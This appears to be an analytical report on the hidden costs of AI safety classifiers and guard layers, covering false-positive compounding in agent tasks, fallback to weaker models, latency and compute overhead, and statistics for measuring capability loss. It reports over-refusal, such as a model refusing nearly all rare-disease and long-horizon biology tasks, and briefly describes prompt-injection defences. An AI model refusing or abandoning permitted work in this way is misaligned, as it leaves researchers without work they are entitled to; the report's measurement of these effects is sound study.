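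Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how much this would hinder a determined rival. One expected a well-funded laboratory in China to learn the pattern within hours and treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the full model's work could recognise the weakened form so easily. A third was notified of a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. This user wrote that the work was good enough that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

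## How does the cost grow in long agent tasks?

In a chat, the user usually loses one answer to a false positive. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It sends a new request at every step, and a guard layer can stop any of these requests, so a long harmless task is more likely to meet a false positive than a short one. The size of this increase depends heavily on the subject. The damage depends on whether the agent then stops, starts again or hands over to a weaker model.

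### From one step to a whole task

Let q be the chance that a guard layer flags a harmless step. If q is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the layer passes one step with probability 1 − q and all n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false flag is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's latest published classifier system flagged ordinary traffic, a 200-step task has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag and a 1,000-step task has a 39% chance. If q were ten times higher, the chances would be 63% and 99%. A developer who wanted 99% of 1,000-step tasks to finish without a false flag would need a q of about 1 in 100,000.

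The steps can be split among several agents. Digital Applied describes tests in which Anthropic put teams of up to ten agents on the same problem. Ten agents that take 100 steps each send as many requests as one agent that takes 1,000, and the risk is the same if the team needs every member's work to finish.

### Why flags cluster

Real flags depend on what the agent is working on, so q varies a lot between tasks. Suppose, as before, that the overall rate is 0.05% but every flag falls on the 1% of work that is in biology, where the layer flags 5% of steps. With 200 steps per task, nearly every biology task gets a flag and no other task does, so the layer affects 1% of tasks instead of 9.5%. The total number of flags is the same, but each biology task gets ten on average.

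The formula therefore overstates the share of all tasks affected whenever some subjects draw more flags than others, but it greatly understates the risk for people who work on those subjects. In this example, a biologist would lose almost all of their tasks, not 9.5% of them.

Mercor tested Fable 5 before and after Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier in July, and the results fit this pattern. Scores fell sharply for diagnosing software faults but hardly changed on professional tasks outside software, which took about 14 tool steps each. Scores on those professional tasks might have fallen little even with many more steps, because the tightened classifier wasn't aimed at their subjects.

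Flags can also cluster within a task. In most agent software, the harness adds the result of each command to the conversation and sends the conversation again with the next request. If a classifier flags a file the agent opened, it may flag later requests too because they can contain the same file. One agent may therefore run for hours without a flag while another is flagged every time it tries to continue.

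### Requests, sessions and tasks

Flag rates can be measured per request, per session or per task. A request is a single step, a session may contain one question or a day's work, and a task is a whole job, which may run over several sessions. The rate per task usually matters most to an agent's user, but even that rate can understate how much work is affected, because long tasks are the most likely to be flagged.

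If a company runs 90 tasks of 10 steps and 10 tasks of 1,000 steps, with q at 0.05% for every step, about 4.4% of its tasks get a flag on average. But those tasks contain 36% of all the steps, because nearly all of them are long. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, could likewise correspond to a much larger share of the work.

Testers can also convert a rate per task into a rough rate per step. If the Terminal-Bench attempts in Anthropic's launch tests typically took 50 steps, the 20.9% that fell back partway through would correspond to about 0.5% per step, ten times the rate in the first example. The 50 steps are a guess, and testers would need to record the actual number to do the conversion properly.

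### Refusals in the middle of an analysis

LatchBio also recorded when refusals occurred in its tests of Fable 5.1. On its biosecurity benchmarks, most came almost immediately, which LatchBio takes as a sign that the input classifier caused them. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. The median attempt of this kind had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands when it stopped.

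About 40% of these interrupted attempts had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on gene activity in single cells. LatchBio infers that the model had usually seen the raw data before the refusal. That is plausible, but the 40% doesn't show that the files caused the refusals. Many of the completed attempts may have opened such files too, but LatchBio gives no figure for them.

A biologist can't assume that an agent will finish a task just because it starts well. The request may pass the input classifier but be refused later, when the agent reads the data or starts to interpret it.

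Fable 5.1 refused every one of LatchBio's long-horizon tasks. Much of this could be because the risk of refusal compounds over many steps. If a long task were equivalent to ten SpatialBench-Verified tasks in a row, each with an independent chance of refusal at the rates LatchBio reported (49.3% in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code), 99.9% of long tasks would fail in Pi and 84% in Claude Code. The subject matter could explain the refusals just as well. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 drug-research tasks on TxBench-PP, so a long task on similar material would probably have failed however the agent divided it up. LatchBio doesn't break its long tasks down by subject, so we can't separate the two explanations.

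### Lost work and restarts

An agent that stops after four commands loses little work, but a task can be much longer than that. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives agents projects that professionals have already completed, in fields from law to manufacturing. The agents work in virtual computers for up to five hours per run. Running Fable 5 in Claude Code on the public tasks cost $2,402 in total, and each task took about $15 and 80 minutes on average. A refusal near the end of a task would waste most of that time and money.

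A benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent refused early or late in a task. Sun and colleagues usually give no partial credit unless the agent's output passes a yes-or-no check, such as whether a file opens without error. An agent that stops just before saving a valid file can therefore score zero, the same as one that stops at the first command. To measure lost work, a tester has to record the time and money spent before each refusal.

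The user can start again, which adds a second cost. If the agent has to return to the beginning after every flag, and flags are independent, the expected number of steps it takes to finish is

E = ((1 − q)⁻ⁿ − 1) / q

For a 1,000-step task at q = 0.05%, this gives about 1,300 steps, or 30% more than the task needs. At q = 0.5%, it gives almost 30,000. If the agent saves its progress and repeats only the flagged step, the expected total is 1,000.5 steps at the lower rate and about 1,005 at the higher one. Saving progress reduces the total far more than a modest improvement in the classifier would, as long as a second attempt can succeed.

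Restarting doesn't help with many real flags. If an agent stopped because a classifier flagged its data, it will read the same data after a restart. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it underestimates the cost of tasks whose content triggers the flag. In the extreme case, the agent never finishes, and each retry adds to the bill.

### Handing over to a weaker model

LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model so that users don't lose their progress. This avoids a restart, but the weaker model then does part of the job, and its share of the work can be much larger than the flag rate.

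In the 1,000-step task at q = 0.05%, the weaker model does 0.05% of the work on average if it handles only the flagged steps, and about 21% if it takes over for good after the first flag. Anthropic's API can keep sending a conversation to the fallback model for about an hour after a flag, so a real task could fall anywhere between these figures.

*Agents' Last Exam* offers some evidence of what a handover costs. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5's pass rate as 22.8% on the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% on those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The article also reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. These four numbers don't agree. If d is the diverted share, then

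22.8(1 − d) + 17.6d = 22.0

and d comes out at about 15%.

The 22.0% also appears in Sun and colleagues' results table, but the table doesn't separate diverted tasks from the rest. The other percentages suggest that 51 of the 152 public tasks were diverted and 101 were untouched, since 23 of 101 is 22.8% and 9 of 51 is 17.6%. Fifty-one diverted tasks would be 34% of the total, close to the reported 35%. The article's scores for other models on the untouched tasks also fit this split, since GPT-5.5's 23.8% matches 24 of 101 and Opus 4.8's 15.8% matches 16 of 101.

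But 23 and 9 make 32 passes, which is 21.1% of 152. The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5, a gap of only one and a half tasks that I can't fully explain. The half may come from averaging repeated runs of a task, which Sun and colleagues did for some of their setups. The 15% estimate is fragile because it depends on a difference of 0.8 points between two pass rates. The larger share, about a third, is more likely to be right.

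If it is, changing models partway through didn't noticeably hurt the result here, but it removed Fable's advantage over Opus. Opus 4.8 working alone passed 24 of the 152 tasks, including 16 of the untouched ones, so it must have passed 8 of the 51 that Fable's safeguards diverted. Fable and Opus together passed 9 of those 51. This matches Anthropic's June system card, which puts Fable's scores close to those of Opus 4.8 where the classifiers trigger.

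If Fable had also passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, it would have solved two or three more, adding about 1.7 points to its overall score. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in 51 tasks. The Terminal-Bench results from Anthropic's launch tests pointed to a much larger loss on flagged attempts, so the loss from a handover probably varies with the kind of work.

These results are from June, and the benchmark has changed since. Snorkel AI, which helps fund it, lists version 1.1 with 122 reference tasks, so the June pass rates shouldn't be compared with newer ones.

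### How the harness changes the result

A loss of 1.7 points is also smaller than the effect of changing the harness. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five harnesses and got overall pass rates from 19.1% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.7's rates ranged from 13.2% to 20.4% across three harnesses. A comparison of guarded and unguarded agents is therefore only useful if both run in the same harness.

The harness can also change how often the guard layer acts, as LatchBio's two refusal rates on SpatialBench-Verified show. One possible reason is that Pi takes more steps than Claude Code. If the chance of a refusal at each step were the same in both harnesses, Pi would have needed about 3.7 times as many steps to reach its 49.3% refusal rate. But Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern outside biosecurity, so step counts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

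The text the classifier reads is another possible reason. A harness writes standing instructions, describes the available tools, decides how much of a command's output to include, and may summarise older parts of the conversation when it gets too long. Each of these choices changes that text. Printing a whole data file might set off a flag that printing only the column names would avoid, although LatchBio didn't test this.

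Harnesses also differ in how they record fallbacks. In the *Agents' Last Exam* runs, Claude Code logged the switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event and did not indicate it in the answer.

### Benign utility

Measuring whole tasks can count all these losses together. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes while a defence is running and there is no attack. A task counts as a success if the agent recovers from a false flag and finishes, and as a failure if the agent stops or the weaker model fails.

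The term "benign utility" is common in research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, has 97 ordinary tasks, such as sorting out a calendar or paying a bill. Testers can run these tasks without any attack, first with a defence off and then with it on, and subtract the second success rate from the first. They measure how well the defence works in separate runs with hidden instructions. One defence in the original study, a detector that scanned tool results for injected instructions, produced so many false positives that benign utility fell sharply.

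CaMeL, a 2025 defence from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, shows that security measures can lower an agent's success rate on tasks without attacks, even when no classifier makes a mistake. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another reads emails and other untrusted text but can't use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before the agent acts. The agent solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this design, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

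Part of that 7-point loss comes from tasks that the planning model can't fully plan in advance. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the model can't write the whole program beforehand because it isn't allowed to read the email. This failure reduces the number of finished tasks but doesn't count as a false positive.

### A guard that asks for another try

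*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks each action an agent proposes on a computer. A second language model receives the task, the state of the screen, the recent steps and a set of safety policies. It predicts what the action will do immediately and how it might affect the task later, then lists any policies the action would break. The software converts that list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

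The researchers ran a GPT-4o agent on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that use computers. In 44 of them, the danger is a delayed one that the agent itself might create, such as storing a password in plain text. The other 56 include hidden instructions from an attacker, so success on those isn't benign utility. The percentages in the paper convert to these counts:

| Guard | Tasks that followed policy (of 100) | Tasks completed (of 100) | Delayed-risk tasks completed (of 44) |
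|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 22 | 10 |
| General safety prompt | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Safety policies added to the prompt | 92 | 17 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93 | 24 | 3 |
| SafePred | 99 | 35 | 11 |

The general safety prompt made the agent safer but nearly useless on tasks with delayed risks. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard that judges each action without predicting its later effects, slightly raised the overall total but lost seven of the ten delayed-risk tasks that the undefended agent had completed. An average over all 100 tasks would not show that loss.

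Chen and colleagues' table gives SafePred's success rate on the delayed-risk tasks as 35%, but this appears to be the rate for all 100 tasks, copied by mistake. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, including 24 of the 56 that were not delayed-risk tasks, so it completed 11 of the 44 delayed-risk tasks, or 25%. On that count, it did about as well on them as the undefended agent. Most of its improvement came from the other 56 tasks, where stopping an attack can also help the agent finish its work.

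The effect of false positives on a long task depends on what happens after a flag. In a separate test on recorded agent runs, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions, and the three other guards tested flagged between 2.5% and 6.2%. At SafePred's rate, an agent that takes 20 safe actions has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm ended the task, most tasks of that length would fail. SafePred instead lets the agent try again. If it allowed three tries and the errors were independent, it would wrongly reject all three only about once in 11,000 steps. Real errors will repeat more often than that, because the second proposal may resemble the first.

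The agent seems to benefit from the explanation as well as from the extra try. Without the step-by-step feedback about risks, it completed 7 of the 44 delayed-risk tasks instead of 11. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits the results for the prompt-based defences, which gave the agent no useful feedback and often left it safe but unable to finish the task.

SafePred calls the second model for every proposed action, and each rejection requires another proposal and another check. Chen and colleagues found that HarmonyGuard used more tokens and took longer than the simpler prompt-based defences, and that SafePred's delay was similar to HarmonyGuard's.

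The second model also makes the comparison with an undefended agent harder to interpret. SafePred's main results used Qwen3-Max, a strong model that in effect helped GPT-4o plan. With other models in that role, overall success ranged from 19% to 38%, and a weak model could leave the agent below the 22% it achieved without a guard. To measure the effect of blocking separately from the planning help, a tester could give the undefended agent the same advice without blocking any of its actions.

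## How much delay and computing do guard layers add?

Guard layers can add almost no delay or computing, or they can make a service noticeably slower. In tests on one agent, a probe on the model's activations added 0.063 milliseconds per query, while a set of firewalls built from language models added 2.82 seconds. The added delay and computing depend mostly on whether the layer runs a second language model and whether the user has to wait for the result.

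### Delay, throughput and memory

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Time per later token is the average gap between the pieces after that. For an answer of N tokens,

total time = time to first token + (N − 1) × time per later token

*ADTGuard* (2026) reports the delay added by a guard that scores an answer while the model writes it. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 512-token answer, the guard raised the time to first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds and the time per later token from 18.7 to 21.0 milliseconds. The total time rose 12%, from 9.65 to 10.85 seconds. Nearly all of the extra 1.2 seconds came from the later tokens.

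The percentage increase in time to first token depends heavily on prompt length. The same guard added 22 to 25 milliseconds at every length tested, which was an increase of 87% for a 128-token prompt and 13% for a 2,048-token prompt.

Engineers also report percentiles, because an average can hide slow requests. P95 is the delay that 95% of requests stay within, and P99 is the delay that 99% stay within. A person who asks one question will rarely wait longer than P99, but an agent that makes 100 guarded calls has a 63% chance of waiting longer than P99 at least once, if the delays are independent.

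Throughput, the number of requests or tokens a system handles per second, can change a lot while delay stays about the same. Suppose a classifier takes 30 milliseconds to check one answer and 32 milliseconds to check 64 answers at once on the same chip. Each user waits about as long, but the chip checks 60 times as many answers per second. A test with one user may therefore overstate how much computing time a guard needs per answer in a busy service.

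A guard model's weights take up chip memory that could otherwise serve more conversations. Developers usually express the guard's computing as a share of what the guarded model uses, and call this share overhead.

### When the user has to wait

Suppose a model takes 200 milliseconds to produce its first token and an input check takes 150. If the check runs first, the user waits 350 milliseconds. If the two run in parallel, the user waits 200, because the check finishes before the first token is ready. The check uses the same computing either way, but running them in parallel wastes some of the main model's work whenever the check blocks a request.

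Parallel checks suit a chatbot better than an agent that can act before the check finishes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that must approve each request before the agent starts and each response before the user sees it, so both checks add to the wait. To keep the wait short, the system uses lightweight checks instead of calling a large reasoning model for every request.

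Checks on the answer can run once at the end, after every few words, or while the model keeps writing. *SentGuard* (2026) gives a formula for each. Let the answer have N tokens in M chunks, let the model write v tokens per second, and let one check take D seconds:

one check at the end: N/v + D

a pause after every chunk: N/v + MD

checks while the model writes: N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N/(Mv))

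Δ is the time by which a check overruns the writing of the next chunk. If the check is faster than the writing, Δ is zero and the user waits only for the last check. The average answer in the study had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds. Putting those numbers into the formulas for a slow and a fast model gives these total times:

| How the check runs | 50 tokens per second | 500 tokens per second |
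|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.20 s | 0.32 s |
| Once at the end | 3.24 s | 0.36 s |
| With a pause after every chunk | 3.78 s | 0.90 s |
| While the model writes | 3.24 s | 0.60 s |

On the slow model, a single check at the end and checks during writing take the same total time. But if the pipeline holds back the answer until the final check, the user sees nothing for 3.24 seconds, whereas with checks during writing, the first ten tokens can appear after about 0.24 seconds. On the fast model, checks during writing can't keep up with the model's output, and the total time nearly doubles.

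### Small models and large models

A classifier of fixed size adds proportionally less overhead to a large model than to a small one. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured several streaming guards on Nvidia H100 chips at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds per token on one chip, and Llama 3 70B took 99.2 milliseconds on two.

On average, every guard could keep pace with both models, so none had to slow the answer down. But the slowest guard used 97% as much chip time per token as the 8B model and about 5% as much as the 70B model. An overhead percentage therefore means little unless the developer also names the guarded model, because the percentage can fall when the same classifier guards a bigger model.

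### The arithmetic of cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and a costlier one only on the cases that the first check finds suspicious. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of requests, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much computing as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, then C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share they report.

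By this formula, the cascade costs 57% less than running the second stage on everything. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would cut the cascade's cost by only 12%, because most of the money goes on the first stage. A much cheaper cascade would need a cheaper first stage.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier it replaced. The researchers attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3, but the inputs are all rounded, which may explain the gap.

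*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tests the same idea on public guard models, sending a request to the larger guard only when the smaller one is uncertain. This requires confidence scores that match accuracy, so that a guard is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Among 18 guard models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6% to 28%. Adjusting the scores after training brought the gap below 2.5% in most cases.

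With adjusted scores, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one stayed within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and used 55% less computing than the larger guard alone. If computing is proportional to model size, the small guard uses a quarter as much as the large one, which implies that it passed about 20% of requests on to the large guard.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a router that sends each input to the guard trained for that type of threat. The router is meant to stop one guard's many tasks from interfering with each other, not to save money, and the cost formula for a cascade doesn't apply to it.

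Cascades also make averages misleading. Suppose the first check takes 10 milliseconds and escalates 5.5% of requests to a second check, which adds 200 milliseconds before the user gets a response. The mean delay is 21 milliseconds and the median is 10, but the 95th percentile is 210. Many of the slow requests are harmless ones on suspicious-looking subjects, so a biologist could wait for the second check on most requests while other users almost never do.

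### Why probes are so cheap

An activation probe used as the first stage needs almost no extra computation, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. If the probe reads L layers with d activations each, its weighted sum takes about 2Ld operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per activation.

In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, L is 46 and d is 4,096, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

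Their final system uses a probe as the first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives C = 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction the researchers report.

The amount of computing such a system adds depends almost entirely on the share of requests the probe escalates, which depends on the traffic. If a company's customers were mostly chemists and the probe escalated half of their requests, the checks would use about nine times as much computing per request as they did in Anthropic's test.

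### From 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic's overhead figures for its first classifiers (23.7%) and for their successor (about 1%) are for different guarded models, so they aren't a direct before-and-after comparison.

The 23.7% figure is an estimate from token prices. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic sampled 1,000 exchanges from its chat service, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The guarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two classifiers built from the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 read each exchange once, one reading the input and the other the output. List prices at the time were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku. At those prices, the average exchange cost 6.7 cents and the classifiers added 1.6 cents, or 23.8%, which matches the published figure within rounding.

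Anthropic calculated the 23.7% as a ratio of prices, without measuring delay. The calculation assumes that the output classifier runs once on a finished answer, but the real one runs while the model is writing. About 97% of the tokens were input, so the percentage would be different for a service with short prompts and long answers.

Anthropic says the new figure of about 1% applies to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Opus 4.0's list price was five times Sonnet's, so by the same price method, the old classifiers, unchanged, would have added only about 4.8% to Opus 4.0.

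A third number often confused with these is the 3.5% "relative compute overhead" that the successor paper's comparison table lists for the final system, the one with the probe. This is a percentage of the computing used by the older classifier system, which the table sets at 100, so it doesn't mean that the guard layers add 3.5% to the guarded model's computing. On the same scale, the single exchange classifier scores 150 and the first cascade 27.8. The final system's guard layers therefore use about 29 times less computing than the reconstructed old ones.

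Anthropic may have arrived at its 1% figure by multiplying 23.7% by 0.035, which gives 0.83%. But that calculation is valid for Opus 4.0 only if the old system would have added 23.7% there too. The price method gives less than 0.2% for the new system on Opus 4.0, so the new system adds little computing by either estimate. Because Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, the 29-fold reduction is the better measure of how much the classifiers improved.

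### Measured delays

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* tests a company chatbot on 215 conversations, adding guard layers one at a time. The chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 70B, and the content and topic checks each use an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Guard layers | Mean | Median | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.93 s | 0.97 s |
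| Content checks on input and output | 1.29 s | 1.31 s | 1.38 s |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
| Plus topic control | 1.44 s | 1.50 s | 1.66 s |

The total increase, which NVIDIA describes as "only half a second", was 58% of the original response time. The 95th-percentile response time rose more, by 0.69 seconds or 71%. The first layer added the most, 0.38 seconds, partly because it has two checks, one of which has to wait for the model's answer. Jailbreak detection and topic control examine only the input, and each added less than a tenth of a second. NVIDIA doesn't say what hardware it used or how many users the system was serving, so another company can't assume it would see the same delays.

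*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) compared a probe with guards that run separate language models. The test agent, Qwen 2.5 32B running on one Nvidia A100 chip, answers questions about a patient's insurance claim and has to withhold other private information. Firewalls that use a language model to filter the agent's inputs and outputs added 2.82 seconds per query. Llama Guard 4 added about 0.38 seconds, and the probe added 0.063 milliseconds.

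Without a guard, the agent took 6.03 seconds on average. Llama Guard raised this to 6.41 seconds, a 6% increase, and the probe made no visible difference. The firewalls would have made the agent 47% slower if their delay were added to the same 6.03 seconds. They took about 45,000 times as long as the probe but used about nine billion times as many operations, so one ratio can't be reliably estimated from the other.

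A probe can take longer than a separate guard to block a request, because it uses the main model's activations and the main model has to process the prompt first. The probe took 632 milliseconds to stop a request, compared with 549 for Llama Guard. The difference matters little if attacks are rare.

Guards that write out their reasoning are slower still. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes one that generates arguments that a prompt is safe and that it is unsafe before classifying it. On one H100, it took 0.664 seconds per prompt and processed 1.5 prompts per second, compared with 0.067 seconds and 15 prompts per second for a similar guard that didn't reason. The paper also cites earlier work in which unrestricted reasoning increased a guard's delay by 171%, while reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 35%.

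The delay from a reasoning guard can still be small relative to a long task. *StepGuard* (2026) tested one on AgentDojo, where it took 0.6 seconds per call and ran 4.22 times per task, for a total of 2.53 seconds. That was 7.24% of the guarded task's total time, which means the guard made the task about 7.8% longer.

### Common faults in reports

Many papers lead with the mean delay. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which stops users from extracting a model's hidden instructions. Over 1,000 queries, its mean delay was 33 milliseconds, but its 99th-percentile delay (P99) was 98.9 milliseconds, three times as long. Throughput was 21.9 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler guards, so an operator would need roughly 60% to 80% more machines than with those guards to handle the same traffic. The mean delay doesn't show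 this, but the paper also reports the P99 and throughput.

Tests without load can mislead in the same way, because requests on a busy system also queue for the guard. In March 2026, the blogger zihaoliu tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, waiting 40 seconds between requests to stay within Anthropic's usage limits. The median delay rose by 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, which was not statistically significant. But the guardrails made three model calls per request instead of one and used 65% more tokens. At full traffic, the extra calls would reach those limits sooner, and the delay would probably grow.

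In the same test, combining blocked and completed requests understated the delay for ordinary users, whose requests are nearly all harmless. The overall median delay was 443 milliseconds, but harmless prompts took about 600 to 960 milliseconds longer. About half of the prompts were attacks, and on direct attacks the guarded system was faster than the unguarded one (1,638 milliseconds against 1,756) because it could refuse before the main model wrote anything. NVIDIA's layered test may have the same problem, since some of its 215 conversations called for a refusal and its table doesn't separate them. Das and Fioretto avoid it by timing interrupted and uninterrupted runs separately.

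Some figures don't make sense as labelled. NVIDIA reports that throughput fell from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second per conversation, a drop of 13%, while the mean response time rose by 58%. If the answers stayed the same length and throughput meant answer tokens divided by response time, throughput should have fallen by 37%. Perhaps the count includes tokens written by the guard models. *NeuroFilter* lists 1.93 gigabytes of memory for Llama Guard 4, yet the model's 12 billion parameters would take up 6 gigabytes even at four bits each. The figure may cover only working memory, in which case it leaves out most of the memory an operator needs.

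The most serious confusion of units is in a comparison of six safety filters by Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. The header of their cost table gives delay in seconds per sample, while the text repeats the same numbers in milliseconds:

| Filter | Delay in the table | Delay in the text |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.028 s | 0.028 ms |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.455 s | 0.455 ms |
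| OpenAI's o3 as a filter | 7.22 s | 7.22 ms |
| GradSafe | 40.67 s | 40.67 ms |

The header, which gives the times in seconds, is almost certainly right. In 0.455 milliseconds, a signal in optical fibre travels about 90 kilometres, which leaves hardly any time to reach OpenAI's servers and return, let alone run a classifier. o3 takes seconds because it reasons in writing before it answers. The text also describes GradSafe as too slow for real-time use, which is true at 41 seconds but would make little sense at 41 milliseconds.

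The correction changes the advice for anyone choosing a filter. Xin and colleagues conclude that most of the filters add minimal overhead, and LlamaGuard's 28-millisecond delay supports that. But 7.22 seconds is far too long to wait before each chat message, and at $0.0096 per sample, checking a million samples with o3 would cost $9,600. The table gives no costs for the other filters, though a company that runs LlamaGuard itself still has to pay for the hardware. The delays are averages over 417 attack samples and combine the input and output checks, so they don't measure how long a harmless user would wait for the first token.

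## Which losses do the usual benchmarks miss?

Most benchmarks are too small to detect rare blocks, and an average score can hide blocks concentrated in one kind of work. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Anthropic had said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because few sessions involve rare diseases.

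### Rare blocks

Suppose a tester sends n harmless prompts through a guard layer, and the layer flags none. If its true false positive rate is α, the chance of that result is (1 − α)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when α is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on α.

A clean run on XSTest's 250 safe prompts therefore gives an upper bound of 1.2%. It can't rule out a rate of 1%, because a layer with that rate would pass all 250 prompts about 8% of the time. To show that a rate is below 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest published classifiers flagged, a tester needs about 6,000 prompts without a flag. If one prompt is flagged, the tester needs about 9,500. A layer that only narrowly meets this target will usually fail the test. At a true rate of 0.04%, for example, it has a 9% chance of passing with 6,000 prompts.

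These counts assume that the prompts are independent. DROP, a reading test, breaks this assumption by asking several questions about each passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A tester who generates 6,000 prompts from 60 templates has the same problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

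### A loss that isn't significant may still be real

A significance test asks whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference. With a small sample, chance can explain even a large difference, so a real loss may go undetected. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends an equivalence test instead. The tester chooses the largest tolerable difference in advance, called the margin, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. The capability tax is a loss, so a one-sided version is enough. The layer passes if

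T + 1.645 × SE < m

where T is the measured tax, SE is its standard error and m is the margin. A layer whose true tax equals the margin has only a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose two developers each measure a loss of 0.5 points and would tolerate a loss of up to 2. The first has a standard error of 0.4 points and the second 1.8, so both could report "no significant loss". But the upper confidence limit is about 1.2 points for the first and 3.5 for the second, so only the first developer has shown that the loss is tolerable.

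Testers need to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that the layer passes. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, was equivalent to the original. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance.

The margin also has to suit the product. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four of the 12 models tested scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, so the researchers treated the versions as equivalent. Ten points may be reasonable for comparing puzzles, but it would be far too wide for a layer meant to flag one request in 2,000.

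*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support, the left side of the formula, instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. If Claude refused 1% of conversations without a guard layer, Anthropic could have reported its non-significant 0.38-point rise in refusals as "less than about 0.7 points".

### Testing the same tasks with and without the layer

Paired tests compare the two versions task by task, which removes much of the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

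SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same tasks. If the two errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, and the tester needs half as many tasks.

The gain is much larger when a developer can reuse the bare model's answers and change only the flagged tasks. For an 80% chance of showing that the tax is below the margin, the number of tasks needed is

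n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × sd / (m − T))²

Here T is the true tax and sd is the standard deviation of the difference on one task. In the earlier 1,000-task example, fallback lowers the score by 1 point. To show that this loss is below 2 points, a developer needs about 20,000 tasks with two separate runs (sd = 0.57) but about 1,000 with reused answers (sd = 0.13).

Singh calculated how many questions it takes to certify that a compressed model scores within 2 points of the original, assuming the two are equally accurate. At typical rates of disagreement between the models, it takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, compared with about 7,700 if the models' answers are not paired by question. For GPQA, the required number is 749, far more than the 198 questions in its Diamond set. By the formula, these counts give an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss. But Singh's equivalence test requires ruling out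 both a loss and a gain of that size, and the chance of doing so is only about 60%.

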